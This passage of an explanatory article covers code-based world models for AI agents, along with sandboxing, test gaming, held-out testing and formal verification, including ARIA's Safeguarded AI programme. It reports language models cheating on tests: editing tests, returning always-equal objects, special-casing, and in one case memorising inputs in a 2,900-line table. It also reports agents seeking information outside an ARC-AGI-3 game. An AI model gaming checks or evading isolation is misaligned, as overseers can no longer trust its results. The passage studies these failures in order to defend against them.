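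A neural network can do better than a program when both have to start from images. On the four tasks Bai and Xiong used, a neural world model averaged 85.8%, compared with 61% for VisualPatchWorld, which depended on hand-built tools to find the objects. Neural networks are still the natural choice for camera images, for cloth, liquids and other things that are hard to describe as a list of objects, and for tasks with plenty of recordings but no known rules.

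Code can also become unreliable when many rules interact. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote perfect programs for artificial worlds with four interacting rules, but accuracy fell to 53% with eight and 15% with 16. These figures describe one small model, and stronger models can handle more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote an almost perfect backgammon program.

### A program that only checks moves

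Sometimes an agent doesn't need to predict the next state. In DeepMind's study of board and card games, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 189 of its 200 games of generalised chess by making an illegal move. A program that only checks whether a move is legal could have prevented those losses, and it would be much smaller than a full world model.

*AutoHarness* (2026), from Google DeepMind, follows this idea. A language model writes code that checks whether a proposed move is legal in the current position. The environment reports illegal moves, and the language model uses these reports to repair the code. During play, the language model proposes a move, and if the code rejects it, the language model has to propose another.

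The paper reports that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition between language models. When it used code it had written, Gemini 2.5 Flash made no illegal moves in 145 text games and outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model.

This code doesn't have to compute the next state or the score, so it is easier to write than a world model and can't give a planner wrong predictions of either. It can still reject a legal move that would have won. More importantly, the agent can't use it to look ahead, so the quality of play depends on the language model, which the agent has to call for every move.

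The same study had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs for choosing moves, which need no language model during play. In 16 single-player games, these programs earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Like the controllers that Ahmed and colleagues tuned for simulated robots, they are useful without predicting anything. But each program serves one goal, whereas a world model can serve a new goal once someone changes the reward, as WorldCoder did in MiniGrid.

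### Written notes instead of a program

A coding agent can also describe the rules in ordinary language and reason from its notes. Rodionov tested this in June and July 2026 while comparing the four versions of the ARC-AGI-3 agent described earlier. The table gives each version's average RHAE on the 25 public games.

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | With a program | Also simplified | Also checked by replay |
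|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| Average | 51.5 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 58.3 |

The version with replay checks came first in all four settings. If the versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, so it probably has an advantage. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because each agent played each game only once. The version with replay checks also got ready-made files and diagnostic tools, and Rodionov didn't test replay checks without simplification, so the gain can't be credited to the replay checks alone.

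Requiring a program but no checks on it didn't help on average. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it lowered the score by 7.7 points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The agent may also not notice when an unchecked program is wrong, which would remove the program's main advantage over notes.

The agents with notes could all run Python, so they could write a short script to search for a route and then discard it. The experiment therefore compares a maintained world model with code written as needed. The success of the agents with notes doesn't contradict the poor results of language models as simulators, because these agents weren't running a language model thousands of times inside a search.

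### What the checks cost

The model and its reasoning effort affected the score more than the method did. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.5 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. With the same model and effort, the best and worst versions differed by 5 to 14 points.

Raising the effort also improved the score with far fewer extra tokens than adding the program did. With GPT-5.5 and notes only, going from high to extra high effort added 13.7 points and used 8% more tokens (weighted by price). Adding the program, simplification and checks at high effort gained 6.8 points and more than tripled the tokens. Using a better model could also raise the score while costing less. GPT-5.5 with notes at extra high effort scored 18.8 points more than GPT-5.4 with checks at the same effort, for about two thirds of the cost at list prices.

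The agents were also slow. Half of all games took more than 4 hours and 26 minutes, and the longest took 53 hours. Rodionov ran the experiments on nine ChatGPT Pro subscriptions that cost $1,800 in total. Paying per token would have been much more expensive. In an early test, it cost about five times the amount estimated from token counts, because OpenAI's servers could reuse less of the earlier input.

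Rodionov then tested the first and last versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after making several improvements to both.

| Effort | Version | Score | Unfinished levels, of 183 | Actions | Weighted tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Notes only | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.3 |
| Extra high | Replay checks | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| Maximum | Notes only | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
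| Maximum | Replay checks | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

All three agents that finished the games used far fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135 for all 183 levels. At maximum effort, the checked version needed 2,353 fewer actions than the version with notes but used 73 million more weighted tokens, or about 31,000 for every action saved. That many extra tokens would be hard to justify in a game with no penalty for extra actions, but might be reasonable for a laboratory robot whose every move takes time and uses up materials.

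At these scores, the public games are hardly useful for comparing methods any more. The checked version scored 0.2 points lower at maximum effort than at extra high effort, although it used fewer actions, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Would the results hold on unfamiliar games?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the 25 games had become public, so the models' training data may include descriptions of the games or solutions to them. To guard against this, Rodionov gave the agents no general internet access and kept the game's name and any mention of ARC out of everything they could see, but a model might still recognise a game from its screen.

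If that happened, it would affect the scores more than the ranking of the methods, since every version used the same models. But it could make the methods look more alike, because an agent that remembers the rules has little use for a world model. Contamination might therefore explain part of the notes agent's success. It is less of a concern with GPT-5.4, where the checked version led the notes version by 5 points at high effort and 13 at extra high effort. With GPT-5.5, the leads were 7 and 2 points, respectively. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could a stronger model needing less help.

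The harder private games, which Rodionov couldn't use, would be a better test. A checked program could do better on them because their rules are harder to track in notes, but notes could do better if the agent spends most of its effort making the program reproduce irrelevant screen details. Running both versions on the private games with the same model would show which effect is larger.

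## What are the dangers of running and trusting code that a model wrote?

Code from a language model can hang or damage the computer that runs it, but ordinary security measures contain most of that danger. Deciding how far to trust the program's predictions is harder. A program can pass its tests by storing the answers, or it can omit the hazard that makes a plan dangerous, and a planner will still use it.

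### Running the code

A planner calls `step()` on many states that are not in any recording, so code that worked in testing can still fail during planning. Suppose a program makes a ball fall with the loop `while y > floor: y -= speed`. If the ball was moving in every recording, the loop always ended during testing. But when the planner tries a state where the ball hangs still above the floor, `speed` is zero and the loop runs forever.

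The usual protection is a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the operating system limits what a program can do.

| What can go wrong | Example in a world model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The code never finishes | A loop waits for a ball that isn't falling | Stop the process after a fixed time |
| It uses up the memory | A function lists every possible position of a puzzle | Cap the memory |
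| It changes files | A debugging line overwrites the recordings | Make everything outside one folder read-only |
| It loads an unsafe package | The model makes up a package name that an attacker has registered | Allow a fixed list of packages and block the network |

Code for many board games needs little beyond Python's own `math` and `random` modules, so the list of allowed packages can be short. The operating system has to enforce the limits, because a program can often regain access to functions such as `open` after they are deleted from inside Python.

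For speed, the planner should run inside the sandbox with the program and return only its chosen action. If every call to `step()` started a new process, at 20 milliseconds each, a CartPole search with 1,000 calls would take 20 seconds instead of 0.05.

When a call exceeds a limit, it is safer to stop the search and send the state and action back to the language model as a failed test than to treat the action as having no effect.

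A sandbox limits the damage from insecure code but doesn't make the code secure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security, and a hidden test then replayed an attack. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of the tasks.

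These tasks are harder than average, because Wu and colleagues chose places where real software had already failed and preferred the complicated ones. Ordinary code seems to be safer. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub in which 12.1% had a detectable weakness, with the highest rates in Python. But automatic scanners miss many weaknesses. In a test on code from GitHub Copilot, which Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) cite in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, a scanner found the weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. In their own study of 32 models, the newest models in all seven families wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but they still wrote working code more often than code that was also secure.

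Most of these flaws matter only if an attacker can influence the program's input. A world model of a grid game gets its states from its own planner, so a missing input check does little harm there. The risk is greater if the program reads web pages or emails, or if somebody later builds it into a larger product. Flaws can also spread from existing code to the code an agent writes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that, in real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. It is therefore worth checking the templates an agent starts from for security flaws too.

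### Passing the tests by storing the answers

A repair loop accepts a program that matches the recordings, even if the program just copies them. Suppose the walker on the door grid from the first section has bumped into the upper wall from the left but has never touched the lower wall. The following program then passes every test. Its helper function `move` applies every rule except the one for walls.

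```python
def step(state, action):
    x, y, has_key, locked = state
    if (x, y, action) == (1, 0, "right"):   # the bump in the recordings
        return state, -1, False
    return move(state, action)
```

The walker now stands in front of the lower wall without the key, in state (1, 2, False, True). The program predicts that "right, right, up" leads through the wall and past the door to the goal, for a total of 8. The best plan that actually works fetches the key first, takes five moves and earns only 6, so the planner sends the walker into the wall.

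*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models game their tests. It changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. With one expected value wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from large software projects and 2.9% of the time on tasks that required a single short function.

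The models cheated in four ways, all of which could also defeat the tests of a world model:

- Some edited the tests, so the recordings should be read-only.
- Some returned objects that count as equal to anything. A script can prevent this by converting every prediction to plain numbers before comparing it.
- Some counted the calls to a function and changed its answer accordingly. Testing the transitions in random order, each from a fresh start, makes this useless.
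- Some wrote special cases for the tests, as in the five-line example. Detecting these requires transitions that the model hasn't seen.

Instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On short tasks with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and report flawed tests. On the larger projects, an option to ask for human help lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Repeated attempts with feedback, which every repair loop relies on, raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%.

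Recorded transitions can also be wrong, for example when a vision tool misplaces an object. If the loop continues until the code reproduces every recorded transition, the model can finish only by writing code that reproduces the error. The prompt should let the model report transitions that seem wrong.

Newer agents still write programs that pass the visible tests and fail others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the length of the code, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. In one run, the agent replaced a compiler with a 2,900-line table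 of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole difference as gaming, which is too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that isn't gaming the tests can also pass the visible ones and fail the hidden ones. It counts a program as gaming only if the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers meant to pass them. Even by this definition, gaming can be hard to identify. In a case from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent made the logic of a date library depend on whether certain settings matched the defaults, because a visible test had set them that way. The resulting line looks like ordinary code. Both kinds of mistake harm a planner equally, but more examples may correct an honest mistake, while a program that copies answers may just copy the new ones.

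The standard remedy is held-out data, meaning recordings that neither the language model nor the repair loop uses. Holding out whole trajectories or levels works best, because neighbouring transitions in one run are often nearly identical. On the door grid, a single held-out run that touched the lower wall would expose the error in the five-line program.

Held-out data loses its value if the loop uses it to choose between programs. Suppose a program gets 5% of transitions wrong. It passes a test of 60 held-out transitions with a probability of

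0.95^60 = 0.046

But if the loop writes 50 such programs, whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.046)^50 = 0.91

So only the finished program should be tested on the held-out games, and if it fails and is repaired, it needs to be tested again on a new set. Held-out games from random play also tend to miss the same rare rules as the original recordings.

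### Information from outside the game

Rodionov audited earlier runs of the ARC-AGI-3 system and found that agents had sometimes sought information outside the game. Rodionov discarded the results from the vulnerable versions because such scores may not show how well an agent learns a game by playing it.

Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this problem, because a correct answer taken from outside also predicts new transitions correctly. The remedy is to isolate the agent, restrict its network access and read its logs before reporting a score. In their security benchmark, Wu and colleagues similarly cut off the network and removed old copies of the code from the agents' workspace. Rodionov notes that such controls don't guarantee protection against a more capable agent.

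### Confident plans from a wrong program

A program can be free of tricks and still produce a harmful plan. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point per step and can take either a 10-step route through a loading bay or a 14-step route along a corridor. A forklift hits the robot on one in 50 trips through the bay.

| Program | Predicted total, loading bay | Predicted total, corridor |
|---|---|---|
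| Leaves out forklifts | −10 | −14 |
| Includes forklifts, a collision costs 10 | −10.2 | −14 |
| Includes forklifts, a collision costs 1,000 | −30 | −14 |

With either of the first two programs, the planner picks the loading bay, and searching longer doesn't change that choice. The program without forklifts passes every test if no collision happened during the recordings. The program with the low penalty predicts every movement correctly, but its reward is wrong. Recordings may not reveal this mistake, because how bad a collision is depends on what people care about.

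An ordinary `step()` function returns a definite answer for any state, including states unlike anything in the recordings, so nothing in its output signals a problem. One remedy is to return "unknown" when no tested rule applies, and to make the planner avoid such states or ask for help. Another is to keep the most important prohibitions outside the program. For example, a separate check could stop the robot from entering the bay while a forklift is moving, whatever total the planner predicts. Irreversible actions should also require a person's approval.

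### Can people find the mistakes by reading the code?

Readable code makes some mistakes easy to find. A reviewer would probably question the special case for (1, 0, "right") in the five-line program, or a collision penalty of only 10 points. In Copilot's code, manual inspection found four times as many weaknesses as the scanner did, but those reviewers had written the benchmark and knew which weakness each sample was meant to test.

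People who don't know what to look for may trust the code too much. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. This gives reason to doubt that being able to read a world model's source code makes people suspicious enough of it, though the experiment did not test reviewers of world models.

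A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is no line to question. The program that leaves out forklifts can be short, tidy and correct in every line. It therefore helps to list the hazards before opening the file, then look for the code that handles each one.

Length makes all of this harder. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 12 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo's 61-line CliffWalking program, but more than 13 hours for the 4,000 lines that PoE-World used for Montezuma's Revenge. Rules also interact, so checking each rule by itself misses more possible interactions as the number of rules grows. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 100 rules form 4,950.

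Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models as reviewers. The models caught 86% to 89% of cheating attempts in short, single-function tasks, but only 42% to 65% in large projects. Human reviewers may do better or worse, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than length.

Reading the plans made with a world model can be quicker than reading its program. Anyone who knows the door grid can see at once that "right, right, up" goes through a wall. Reviewers can ask the planner for its best plans from a range of starting states and look for any that seem too good. This helps them find the predictions most likely to cause harm, but it doesn't reveal good plans that the program wrongly rejects.

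### What a proof can and can't show

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every case, not just the tested ones. On the correct door grid, the property might be that a walker without the key never enters the locked doorway. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations of column, row, key and lock, with four actions for each, so checking 192 cases is enough to prove the property. Larger programs have too many states to list, so verification tools reason about groups of states at once.

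A proof is harder to game than a set of tests, as David Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about a British research programme. The five-line program passes all its recorded tests, but any attempt to prove that the walker never enters a wall would fail.

Somebody still has to state the right property, though, and the proof concerns only the program. If the real door has a broken lock, the walker can enter without the key even though the proof is valid. Reasoning about `step()` can't show that it matches the world. That requires observation, which never covers every case.

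### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of much more powerful AI systems on an explicit world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof that it does, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

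Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

They argue mainly that testing can find failures but can't rule them out, especially when an AI system enters new situations or faces an opponent who searches for weaknesses. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

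They also explain how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If a plan of n steps is provably safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, the formula for compounding errors from the first section. If ε is one in a million, a plan of 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of being safe. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

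Critics focus on this gap. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It guarded against bugs in the program, but not against a broken transistor or an unexpected gust of wind. By one estimate he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission, so even perfect verification would leave the other 80%. Dickson also doubts that anyone will soon be able to model threats that involve human bodies or societies.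 Part of his criticism addresses a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, because he describes guarantees of a zero failure rate, while their definition also accepts limits on probabilities.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee if its predictions are cautious enough. Suppose a robot needs between 0.3 and 0.5 metres to stop, and the edge of the table is 0.45 metres away. If the program predicts 0.4 metres, the verifier would accept the move. A cautious program returns the whole range, so the verifier rejects it. Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller when observations contradict the model. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

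In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and useful for the problems that matter. A range that includes every possible outcome may be so wide that the verifier rejects every plan. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring, but thinks it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect that the model is wrong. The first objection is more serious. If the robot needs 0.6 metres to stop because the table is wet, the range was wrong too, and the monitor may detect the error only when the robot is already falling.

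### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it to show that AI could control important physical systems with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans. The programme has since changed direction.

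In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned effort to train specialised AI models because general models were improving faster than expected. The £18 million set aside for that effort went to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in the plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

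ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, but existing projects will run to their planned end. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to the critics. But the new focus also avoids much of the critics' objection, because software has exact rules, so the gap between the model and the real system is smaller than it would be for a power grid. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified software, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a manned helicopter.

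Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare a model with incoming observations. For a world model written as code, the assumptions to audit include the transition rules and the reward.
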